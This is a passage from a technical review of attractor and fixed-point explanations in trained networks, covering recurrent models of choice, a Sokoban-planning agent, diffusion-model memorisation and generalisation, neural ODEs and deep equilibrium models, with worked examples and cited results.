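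The selection vector of the small network's slow mode is proportional to (1, 2.3), with the side first and the block second. An observation of strength 1 on the right enters as (0.20, 0.04), so it changes the slow mode by 0.20 + 2.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.29, up to a constant factor. More than two thirds of this change comes through the side estimate, even though the slow mode mainly stores the block. This helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found that the large network's block estimate moved too far after a single trial with strong evidence. The ideal observer first infers the side of the stimulus and then updates its block estimate from the side alone, whereas the network updates both estimates at every step.

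The equations also show how little the network uses rewards. A reward is evidence that the current block matches the side the network just chose. A fixed weight on r pushes the block estimate in the same direction whichever side that was, so the network would have to combine the feedback with its own choice to learn from it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it did not learn to do this because the calculation is harder and its choices were usually right. They also trained the network on the correct answers rather than on rewards. Their result is good evidence for a slow manifold that accumulates observations, but it provides little evidence about how a network learns from rewards.

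### Very small models of animal choices

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted small recurrent networks directly to the choices of animals and humans, so they had no large network to reduce. They found that networks with only one to four units often outperformed classical cognitive models. With so few units, a phase portrait (a plot of how the state changes from each starting value) can show all of the dynamics.

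A classical learning rule illustrates how to read one. Suppose V is the estimated value of an option, and after each outcome r the estimate closes 30% of the gap:

V(t+1) = V(t) + 0.3 (r − V(t)).

When the reward is 1, the phase portrait is a straight line that crosses zero at V = 1, so 1 is a stable fixed point. When there is no reward, the stable fixed point is 0. If V starts at 0, two rewards followed by no reward move it to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.357. The estimate keeps moving because the outcomes keep changing, and the fixed points only show where each outcome pushes it. A small recurrent network can learn curves instead of straight lines, which lets it represent strategies that the classical rule cannot.

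Ji-An and colleagues train their networks to imitate choices rather than to earn rewards, so the networks' phase portraits are hypotheses about an animal's strategy. A network may fit behaviour closely without using the same dynamics as the animal. The same problem affects the models of neural recordings that Versteeg and colleagues discuss.

### Planning in an agent that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze until each one stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the player has to plan ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules.

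The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times for each move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that matches the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them represent planned paths. In a path channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means a box or the player will move right from there.

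The network builds its plan in several steps:

1. It activates short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Its recurrent weights extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension.
4. The same weights carry negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
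5. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account with interventions. When they erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 random path channels. Changing the values in the channels for box and player movements made the agent take a different move in 88.1% of cases. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

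Taufeeque and colleagues explain the network mainly by what each channel means and by the weights that move activity from one square to the next. Most of this explanation does not involve attractors, and they did not search for fixed points or linearise the network. The competition between paths is the closest to an attractor mechanism. The competing path channels seem to work like the two-unit network from the section on continuous attractors once its mutual inhibition was strong enough to leave only two stable states. When they removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, both paths remained active.

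Even if each finished plan is a stable state, listing these states would not explain which plan the network chooses. It tends to choose shorter paths because they take fewer steps to connect a box to a target and so enter the competition between plans earlier. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The choice therefore depends on the transient, when the plan is still growing. Giving this type of network more time, by showing it the first position ten times before it had to move, raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

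This is stronger causal evidence than Mante and colleagues had for the line attractor, and it comes from an agent that did learn from rewards, but it mostly supports a different kind of explanation. That kind of explanation may suit Sokoban because the network's layout matches the board, so individual channels have a readable meaning. A similar inspection of Mante and colleagues' network would have found much less, because each unit mixes several variables.

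*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) gives attractors a larger role. The theory builds on recordings from sequence-memory tasks, in which different groups of neurons represent different future moments. A single pattern of activity can therefore represent a whole plan, and attractor dynamics let the network settle into a suitable pattern. The researchers built one network by hand to implement this mechanism, and found that trained recurrent networks converged on similar principles.

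The Sokoban network separates future moments more coarsely. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the earlier move and a long-term channel holds the later one. Jensen and colleagues' trained networks are better evidence for planning by attractors than their hand-built one, because nobody built the mechanism into them. The similarity doesn't establish whether large game-playing agents plan the same way, since their training and architecture may be quite different.

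Hawes and Nolan trained recurrent networks on another goal-directed task, in which an agent has to find a hidden location on a track. The agent's position on the track corresponded to a place on a circular manifold, and its speed to the height along it. This describes where the activity lies, but further tests would be needed to show that the manifold is an attractor and that the agent uses it to find the goal.

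### Attractors built into a model

*Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a "policy" and a "reward". These terms come from generative flow networks, a method for training a model to produce outcomes in proportion to a given score. No agent acts in an environment, so the paper is not evidence for attractors in reinforcement learning. The model's state follows a noisy path to an end point, much as in a diffusion model, but the model does not generate images by removing noise from them, so the paper is not evidence for attractors in diffusion models either.

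The model turns an image x into a short sequence of symbols, w. Each sequence has its own point z_w in state space, and the state should end near the point of a sequence that describes the image well. The training target for the final state z_T and the sequence is

P(z_T, w | x) ∝ s(x, z_w) · N(z_T | z_w, ε²) · P(w).

The first factor measures how well the sequence represents the image, and the last is the model's prior probability for that sequence. The middle factor is a bell curve centred on z_w. In the simplest experiment, ε is 0.04, so the factor falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of 0.04 and to about 1% at 0.12. Training therefore rewards the model for ending close to one of these points. Nam and colleagues built the attractors into the objective rather than discovering them in a network trained for another purpose.

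Training still determines where the points lie and what the symbols mean. When the data formed 16 clusters in a 4 × 4 grid, the points moved to the centres of the clusters. The model represented each cluster with two symbols, one for the row and one for the column, although the set-up did not assign these meanings.

A second experiment tested how well a linear decoder could recover the features of simple coloured shapes from the symbols. Nam and colleagues compared the full model with a version that chose the symbols directly from the initial state, without any attractor dynamics:

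| Feature | With attractor dynamics | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| Vertical position | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Size | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| Shape | 56.0% | 88.7% |
| Colour | 69.2% | 92.9% |
| Red component | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Green component | 85.8% | 98.1% |
| Blue component | 84.5% | 98.6% |

The version without attractor dynamics did better on five of the eight features, sometimes by a wide margin. The experiment shows that a network can learn to settle into states that represent combinations of symbols, but settling did not generally make the symbols more informative.

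*Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) also builds the dynamics into its model, which generates sequences of outputs from a sensed physical state. One neural network defines a landscape on which the state tends to move downhill, and another adds a drift. The design guarantees that basins exist and that the state can switch between them through ghosts, the slow regions left by vanished fixed points. Finding basins in the trained model would therefore only confirm its design. Removing the dynamics and measuring the change in performance, as Nam and colleagues did, would test whether the basins are useful.

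## Diffusion models: stored examples, data manifolds and new images

Nam and colleagues wrote attractors into their training objective, whereas a diffusion model's objective only rewards accurate estimates of clean data. Yet a model that met this objective perfectly would have an attractor at every training example and would generate only copies of the training data. An explanation of a real diffusion model based on its attractors therefore has to account for how the model generates new images.

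### Generation as a flow

During training, the denoiser receives an example plus Gaussian noise of variance s and has to estimate the original. For a noisy state x, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced x, weighted by their probabilities. Call this average D(x). Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use an older formula that links it to the density p of the noisy data:

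∇ log p(x) = (D(x) − x) / s.

The left-hand side is the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy data increases fastest. It points from the noisy state towards the estimated clean one, so a network that removes noise also provides the score.

Generation lowers s from a high value to zero. In the deterministic version, lowering s by a small amount δ moves the state by

δ (D(x) − x) / 2s.

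Other samplers move the state twice as far towards the estimate and then add a little fresh noise. Both rules change with s, so the fixed points in this section are frozen-time fixed points, meaning states that equal their own clean estimate, D(x) = x, at a given s.

A fixed point of D is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of D at that point is below 1. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that for an exact denoiser, this Jacobian is the covariance of the clean data given x, divided by the noise variance s. A fixed point therefore becomes unstable when the variance of the clean data given x exceeds s in some direction.

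### Two data points

Suppose the training set consists of the numbers −1 and 1. The odds that a noisy value x came from 1 rather than −1 are e^(2x/s) to 1, and the average of the two possibilities is

D(x) = tanh(x/s).

The slope of tanh(x/s) at 0 is 1/s. When s is above 1, the only solution of x = tanh(x/s) is 0, and it is stable. When s falls below 1, 0 becomes unstable and a stable point appears on each side of it. These two points are at about ±0.53 when s = 0.9 and ±0.96 when s = 0.5, and they approach the data points as s goes to zero. Hunter's family dx/dt = μx − x³ changes in the same way as μ rises through zero.

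Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the rule treats −1 and 1 alike but each trajectory ends at only one of them. The equation x = tanh(x/s) also describes how a simple model of a magnet acquires a north and a south pole as it cools. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) argues that symmetry breaking in diffusion models always belongs to the same class of transitions as the magnet's. Real data have more than two groups, and according to *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025), generation passes through a sequence of such transitions.

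The frozen-time fixed points do not tell us where the state is. The table follows a deterministic trajectory that starts at 5 when s = 100:

| Noise variance s | Stable frozen-time fixed points | State |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | ±0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | ±1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | ±1.00 | 0.97 |

At s = 1 the only fixed point is 0, but the state is at 0.79 because the noise level fell too fast for the state to settle. The state reaches a fixed point only at the very end. The fixed points predict the outcome, since any trajectory that starts above 0 ends at 1. But with a deterministic sampler, the outcome was already determined at s = 100, long before the two stable points appeared.

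When fresh noise is added at every step, the outcome stays undecided for longer. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) measures how long by copying a partly generated state, continuing the two copies with independent noise and counting how often they end in the same class. In the two-point example, the copies agree half the time at very high noise, 78% of the time at s = 1 and 88% at s = 0.5. The outcome is therefore settled gradually, and the two stable points appear partway through.

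### Choosing a class

Biroli and colleagues call the transition at which a trajectory commits to a class speciation. They predict its time from a single property of the data, the variance Λ along the direction in which the data vary most. Their forward process shrinks the data by a factor of e^(−t) while adding noise, and speciation happens at the time t_S at which

Λ e^(−2t_S) = 1.

In the units used above, this means the classes separate at roughly s = Λ, when the noise has fallen to about the size of the largest variation in the data. The rule agrees with the two-point example, where the variance is 1.

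Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores. Λ ranged from 3.05 for the smallest ImageNet pictures to 60.52 for the LSUN pictures, which gives predicted speciation times t_S of 0.56 and 2.05. A separate classifier judged the class of each generated image. When they divided time by the predicted t_S, the curves showing how often two copies had the same class looked much the same for all five datasets.

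This prediction succeeds without using any information about the network's weights. It explains why any accurate denoiser, whatever its architecture, would commit to a class at about this time. The explanation is close to what Ross calls a minimal model explanation. Because it applies to any accurate denoiser, it reveals little about how a particular network computes its estimate.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two data points but found a different critical value. Their forward process multiplies the data by θ and adds noise of variance 1 − θ². In the reverse direction, 0 becomes unstable when θ rises above √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, which corresponds to s = √2 rather than s = 1. The values differ because their rule also undoes the shrinking of the data. Removing the fresh noise from their process and correcting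 the step size accordingly makes 0 unstable at every noise level.

All these versions generate the same distribution from the same data, so when a frozen-time fixed point becomes unstable depends partly on the sampler. The value s = 1 is less dependent on the sampler, because it marks where the density of the noisy data changes from one peak to two, and rescaling the state does not affect the number of peaks. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) changes the sampler by adding a suitable circulating drift, which alters the time of speciation but not the criterion for the later collapse onto training examples.

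Raya and Ambrogioni also tested their account on trained image models. If early fluctuations only carry the state back to a central fixed point, a sampler should be able to skip the early steps. They started generation at progressively later times and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. The FID stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting time and then rose sharply. Starting late from a suitable Gaussian also improved samplers that take few steps. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, for example, it lowered the FID of a five-step sampler from 44.61 to 26.36.

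The result confirms that little of interest happens early, but it does not require a fixed point. Under enough noise, almost any data look like a single bell curve. If we replace the two data points with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, the trajectory in the table still reaches 1.65 at s = 10. The paths separate only later, and at s = 1 the state is 0.70 instead of 0.79. A sampler can skip the early steps because a simple formula gives the same answer, whether or not the sampler's version of 0 is stable.

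### Collapse onto training examples

With a finite training set, the exact density of the noisy data is a sum of bell curves, one around each example. At high noise, the curves overlap so much that their sum nearly matches the noisy version of the true distribution. At low noise, they separate, and the state is trapped near one example. Biroli and colleagues call this second transition collapse.

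They estimate when it happens by comparing volumes. Noisy versions of one example fill a ball whose size depends on s, and collapse occurs when the n balls together are just large enough to cover the region that noisy data occupy. For data with variance σ² in each of d directions, their formula becomes, in the units used here,

s_C = σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1).

For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, d = 3,072 and s_C is about 141σ². The training image that the state will end at is therefore fixed while the noise is still about twelve times as strong as the data. Delaying the collapse until s = σ² would take 2^1536 images, or about 10^462. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only illustrative. But Biroli and colleagues conclude more generally that avoiding collapse with the exact score takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the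 dimension.

The trained networks collapsed when the training sets were small (2,000 ImageNet pictures or 200 LSUN pictures). *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same two transitions for models whose data are discrete symbols rather than continuous numbers.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the collapse as positive feedback. The closer the state is to one training example, the more weight that example has in the average D(x), and the more strongly D(x) pulls the state towards it. Exactly reversing the noising process recovers the distribution it started from, which for a finite training set consists only of the training examples. The network can therefore produce new images only because its score differs from the exact one.

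### Generation as recall

The attractors of the exact score invite a comparison with associative memories. A Hopfield network, the classic example, stores patterns as the minima of an energy function and recalls one by moving downhill from a damaged or partial version of it. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, showed that a diffusion model trained on a finite set of patterns has essentially the same energy as a modern Hopfield network. If the stored examples are a₁, …, a_n, this energy is

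E(x) = −2s log Σ exp(−|x − a_i|² / 2s).

A Hopfield network keeps s constant and moves downhill in energy without noise, while a diffusion model gradually lowers s and may add noise. That noise fades as s approaches zero, so both end at stored patterns. Changing s also changes the energy landscape during recall. Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory in Plain Sight* that diffusion models therefore lack the stability guarantee of associative memories. Their outputs depend on a well-chosen schedule of noise levels and step sizes.

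*Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to new images. When a Hopfield network is given more patterns than it can store, its energy function develops minima that match none of them. Researchers call these minima spurious states and usually regard them as errors. Pham and colleagues propose that in diffusion models, spurious states are the first sign of generalisation.

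For each of four image datasets, they trained models on 38 training sets, from two images up to the full dataset. From each model they generated four times as many images as it had seen in training, and sorted them by two distances:

- a memorised image is close to a training image;
- a spurious image is close to another generated image but to no training image;
- a generalised image is close to neither.

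As the training set grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes. One model trained on images of clothing repeatedly produced a shirt with a single sleeve, although no such shirt was in its training set. Trajectories from different random starts ended at the same new image, as they would if that image were an attractor.

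The theory behind the prediction is weaker than this observation. Pham and colleagues argue from the exact energy, which can have a single minimum between two patterns when s is large enough. In the two-point example, this minimum is the fixed point at 0, but it becomes unstable when s falls to 1, and no finished output comes from it. The exact energy therefore cannot produce the one-sleeved shirt, which must come from the network's approximation. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that extending their argument to finite networks is not trivial.

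Their basin measurements also need careful interpretation. They added noise to an image, checked how much the model could still reverse, and treated the resulting distance R as the radius of a ball. Memorised images had the largest volumes, spurious images had smaller ones, and generalised images had much smaller ones still. The volume grows as R^N, where N is the number of values in an image. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a 1% larger radius gives a volume about 10¹³ times as large. The order of the three groups is informative, but large gaps in volume could reflect small differences in distance.

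### What a network learns instead of the exact score

A small change to the two-point example shows how an inexact score can produce new data. At low noise, the exact denoiser jumps from −1 to 1 very close to 0. Suppose a network learns a smoother function, with D(x) = x between −1 and 1 and a constant value on either side. Every number in that interval is then a fixed point, so a line attractor replaces the two isolated attractors. If the network used this function from s = 0.5 onwards, the trajectory in the table would stop at 0.80, which is not in the training set. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) deliberately smooths the score to keep trajectories from collapsing too early.

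For images, the question is why the smoothing produces plausible pictures rather than blurred averages. Kadkhodaie and colleagues first showed that networks depart from the exact score systematically. They split a set of face photographs into two non-overlapping parts, trained a network on each, and gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced one of its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that matched no image in either training set.

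The exact scores of the two training sets would have led to different faces, so the networks must have learned something that depends on faces in general and on the architecture, but hardly at all on which photographs were used for training. Their agreement does not prove that they learned the true distribution, because two networks of the same design can share the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues make this distinction, defining generalisation as independence from the particular training set.

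To find what the networks have in common, they looked at the Jacobian of the denoiser. For a network without additive constants, the output is exactly

D(x) = Σ λ_k (e_k · x) e_k,

where e_k are the Jacobian's eigenvectors and λ_k its eigenvalues, and both depend on x. (The formula assumes a symmetric Jacobian, which is approximately true of these networks.) The denoiser keeps the components of x whose eigenvalues are near 1 and removes those whose eigenvalues are near 0. In the trained networks, the eigenvectors were wave-like patterns that followed the contours in the image and filled the smooth areas between them.

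These wave-like patterns suit photographs, so they could come from the training data alone. To test this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would work better. The networks still kept some wave-like components and denoised less well than they could have, so the patterns are partly a bias of the network. This bias may depend on the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the account for convolutional networks but reports that diffusion transformers do not appear to have such wave-like patterns.

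Kamb and Ganguli explain how convolutional diffusion models generate individual images. In a convolutional network, the estimate for each pixel depends on a window around it, and the same rule applies at every position. They calculated the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares the window around each pixel with every patch of that size in the training images, and moves the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the matching patches. Distant pixels can follow patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

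The simplest case has a training set of one black image and one white image, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels. A model that uses the exact score can only produce one of these two images. With the restrictions, it can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. A vertical stripe two pixels wide meets this condition because six of the nine pixels in each stripe pixel's window are in the stripe, but a stripe one pixel wide does not. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

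When Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise, the outputs agreed closely, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 in most comparisons. (Their abstract gives somewhat higher values for some datasets than their detailed results.) The formula involves no training, but they set its window size at each noise level to match the trained networks. The window shrinks as generation proceeds, to less than about five pixels near the end. This explains the familiar fault of trousers with the wrong number of legs, because distant parts of a picture can each develop into a leg without any check on the total. The formula reproduced trousers with three legs from the same starting noise as the networks.

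This meets the second standard from the first section, successful prediction, for single images. Attractors still have a role, because the new images are fixed points of a denoiser that uses only local information. At the end of generation, each pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches the window around it. Many current models also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. For one such model, the formula's predictions had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score. In many of these images, the network seemed to extract a coherent object from the mosaic of patches, which the formula does not explain.

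Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, add that a network may be able to represent the exact score and still not learn it in the time available. They trained a U-Net, a common convolutional design, with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small grey face images. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of images. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image:

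| Training images | Good images from step | Copying from step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 32,768 | about 100,000 | about 10 million |

The second column of steps extrapolates their rule of 300 steps per image. By the same rule, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before it made good images. Larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire set at every step. In that experiment, the network had trained on every image equally often after a given number of steps, whatever the size of the set. This rules out the number of repetitions per image as the explanation for when copying begins.

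They explain the delay with a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so they can calculate how training proceeds. The score it learns has a smooth part, close to the score of the true distribution, and an irregular part that depends on the particular training examples. The network learns the smooth part quickly and the irregular part slowly, and the irregular part takes longer to learn as the training set grows. In the two-point example, the irregular part is the steep jump at 0.

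The two accounts seem to fit together. The window of Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net can cover the whole picture, so its architecture does not force it to work locally. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net also copied whole faces when trained on few of them. Local rules may be among the first things such a network learns, and with enough data, training may stop before it gets much further. Nobody has shown this directly, and Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with one to sixteen million parameters.

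### Basins around copied images

Large image models do sometimes copy training images. The attractor account predicts that keeping a trajectory out of a training image's basin should prevent the copy without reducing image quality. Memon, Togelius and Mitsufuji (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, tested this in models that generate images from a prompt. Such models usually apply classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's estimates with and without the prompt. Memon and colleagues found that guidance applied inside a basin steers the trajectory to the copied image. When they delayed guidance until the trajectory had passed a transition point, the model produced new, high-quality images that matched the prompt. Initially guiding the trajectory in the opposite direction let it escape the basin sooner.

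Two papers from late 2026 study the basins themselves. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) tracks the shape of the learned energy during training on 512 to 2,048 faces, looking for early signs of memorisation. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) describes the geometry of basins in models with and without prompts. It uses this geometry to reduce memorisation in two ways, by suppressing the dominant mode during training and by detecting trajectories that are entering a basin during generation and steering them away. A low-dimensional approximation of the geometry was enough, and the steering also worked in large text-to-image models.

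These interventions are closer to the third standard than anything else in this section, because changing the state or the training had the predicted effect on the output. They support basins as an explanation of copying, but leave open whether an ordinary new image also has its own basin. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that most do not, since their generalised images almost never recurred. Pham's thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), extends the associative-memory view to diffusion models of language and describes memorisation and generalisation as coexisting in them.

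### The data manifold as an attractor

If new images have no separate basins, they may share one. Images of a face from different angles, for example, form a smooth surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and a denoiser pulls noisy images back towards it. Some researchers call this surface, the data manifold, the diffusion model's attractor.

Pham and colleagues give an example with data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. At high noise the only frozen-time fixed point is the centre. Once s falls below ½, the variance of the data in each direction, the centre becomes unstable and a ring of fixed points appears around it. The denoiser pulls states towards the ring and, by symmetry, does not move them along it. The ring is therefore a continuous attractor, as defined in the second section, as long as the noise level stays constant.

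A finite training set breaks the ring into separate points, just as small changes to the weights break a ring attractor in a recurrent network. How noticeable this is depends on the noise. Suppose training examples are evenly spaced along a line. When the standard deviation of the noise is half the spacing, the density at an example is only 3% higher than halfway between two examples. When it is a quarter of the spacing, the density is 3.7 times as high. An exact denoiser therefore has a nearly continuous attractor until the noise is smaller than the gaps in the data, and after that its only attractors are the stored examples. Pham and colleagues saw this in models they trained on the circle. With two training points, each had its own basin. With nine, some minima appeared away from the training points, and with 1,000 the low-energy states formed a continuous ring.

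Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use the score to measure how many dimensions such a manifold has. They prove that as the noise goes to zero, the score at a point near the manifold points straight at it. Scores around one location therefore fill the directions perpendicular to the manifold and leave out the directions along it. The method has four steps:

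1. Choose a data point and make many slightly noisy copies of it, four times as many as there are pixel values.
2. Compute the score at each copy and collect the results in a matrix.
3. Find the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly the scores extend in each direction.
4. Count the singular values that are close to zero. Their number is the dimension of the manifold.

The estimates were accurate for manifolds of known dimension, including curved ones on which older methods failed:

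| Data | True dimension | From the score | From nearest neighbours | From probabilistic PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled curve in 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 98 |
| 50-dimensional sphere | 50 | 51 | 35.5 | 51 |
| Images of soft blobs | 100 | 98 | 39.7 | 985 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | unknown | 152 | 14.1 | 706 |

For the handwritten digits, the estimated manifold dimension ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Stanczuk and colleagues checked the estimate of 152 by training networks to compress the digits into different numbers of values. Using more than about 152 values hardly improved the reconstruction. The figure is still less certain than the others, because it is the largest of many local estimates and the proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold.

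A dimension of 152 means that a finished digit could vary slightly in 152 independent ways and still look like training data. The dimension can also help to identify copying, because a memorised image can vary in fewer directions. But it reveals little about how the model made the image, because any two models that learned the same distribution would give the same number, whatever their architecture and whatever paths their trajectories took. The method also measures the dimension at a low noise level, where the score points almost exactly at the manifold, so the remaining steps move the image onto the manifold but barely along it. Whether the digit is a 1 or a 9, and which way it slants, was decided earlier, when the noise was stronger and the frozen-time fixed points were different.

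A diffusion model that kept running after the noise was gone would not stay on the data manifold either. In *Diffusion RNN*, Liu and Kim built a recurrent version of a diffusion model that can run past the point where generation normally stops. As it continued, its states contracted from the learned distribution to two-dimensional shells, then to one-dimensional skeletons, and finally to isolated fixed points. To produce realistic data, this network had to stop at the learned distribution, before it reached its attractors.

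## Neural ODEs and networks defined by an equilibrium

A neural ODE also stops at a set time, whether or not its state has settled. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, derived the model from residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to the state. With more layers and smaller changes, the sequence of layers approaches a continuous flow:

dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ).

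Here θ stands for the network's weights, h(0) is the input and h(T) is the output. On handwritten digits, this model misclassified 0.42% of test images, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many weights.

If f does not depend on t, the model has ordinary fixed points, though these may explain little about its output. Otherwise, it has only frozen-time fixed points, as a diffusion model does.

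### What a flow can do by time T

Suppose the learned flow is dx/dt = x − x³ and the classifier answers "yes" if x(T) is above 0.5. With T = 1, an input of x(0) = 0.1 ends at 0.26 and an input of 0.5 ends at 0.84, so they get different answers although both lie in the basin of the attractor at 1. The boundary between the answers is at x(0) ≈ 0.21, where the flow has no fixed point. With T = 5, the boundary moves to about 0.004, close to the edge of the basin at 0. The attractors therefore predict the answers well only if the flow has enough time to bring most inputs close to an attractor.

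Even then, the states do not merge. If f changes with the state at a rate of at most L, two trajectories that start a distance d apart are still at least d·e^(−LT) apart at time T. Trajectories that start at 0.5 and 0.6, for example, are 0.0015 apart after three units of time and about a billionth apart after ten. As Chen and colleagues note, a flow with unique solutions is invertible, so h(T) determines the input exactly. In practice, rounding and noise can erase such small differences, but an analyst cannot conclude from the attractor alone that the output has lost them.

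Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, showed that this property also limits what a neural ODE can compute. No one-dimensional flow can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, because the two trajectories would have to meet at some moment and would be identical from then on. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on this swap, it sent every input to about 0, which minimises the squared error if the order of the points cannot change. An analyst would see the states contract towards a single value because the network had failed at the task.

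A residual network can swap h and −h because its state jumps. With f(h) = −2h, one step of size 1 gives h − 2h = −h, whereas the continuous flow shrinks h to 0.135h over the same time. The point 0 is stable in the continuous system, but in the one-step version the state flips sign at every step and never approaches 0. A fixed-point analysis should therefore use the same solver and step size as the network.

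In higher dimensions, the flow can bend and stretch the space of inputs but cannot tear it. Dupont and colleagues proved that a neural ODE followed by a linear layer cannot separate a ball from a shell that surrounds it. When trained on a finite sample of points, the network learned to separate a disc from a ring, but only by squeezing the inner points through gaps between the outer ones. The resulting flow was harder to solve and generalised poorly.

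Their remedy is to add coordinates that start at zero. With one extra coordinate a, the swap becomes a half turn:

dx/dt = −πa

da/dt = πx.

At T = 1, the state (−1, 0) has moved to (1, 0) and the state (1, 0) to (−1, 0). At T = 2, every state is back where it began, so the flow's output depends on when it stops. The only fixed point is the centre, and no other state approaches it, so the flow solves the task exactly without an attractor.

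Adding dimensions also helped with images. When Dupont and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of weights, it raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10. But *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) proves that even with added dimensions, a flow without linear layers before and after it cannot represent certain maps, including some with a simple peak or valley.

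### Equilibria by design

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) describes networks whose output is a fixed point by definition. Given an input x, the model solves

z* = f(z*, x)

and returns z*. The input is not the starting state, as it is in a neural ODE, but a constant that sets where the fixed point lies. This removes the obstacle to the swap. With f(z, x) = 0.5z − 0.5x, the fixed point is −x. Starting from z = 0 with x = 1, repeated updates give −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 and so on towards −1. With x = −1, they approach 1. The two paths follow different rules, so nothing prevents them from crossing.

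Any root-finding algorithm that reaches the fixed point gives the same output, whatever path it takes. Training needs to store only the equilibrium, the input and the weights, instead of every intermediate state. But the equation can have more than one solution. For example, at x = 0, z = tanh(2z + x) is the equation from the two-point diffusion example with s = 0.5. It has one solution at 0 and one on each side, so the output could depend on where the search begins. Repeated updates would never settle at 0, which is unstable, but another root-finding algorithm might return it. The paper notes that f generally needs to be stable and constrained for the model to find its equilibrium reliably.

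A deep equilibrium model is designed to compute its output from a fixed point of a learned function f, so finding that point confirms only that the solver worked. An analyst still has to explain why the fixed point of f gives the right output for each input.

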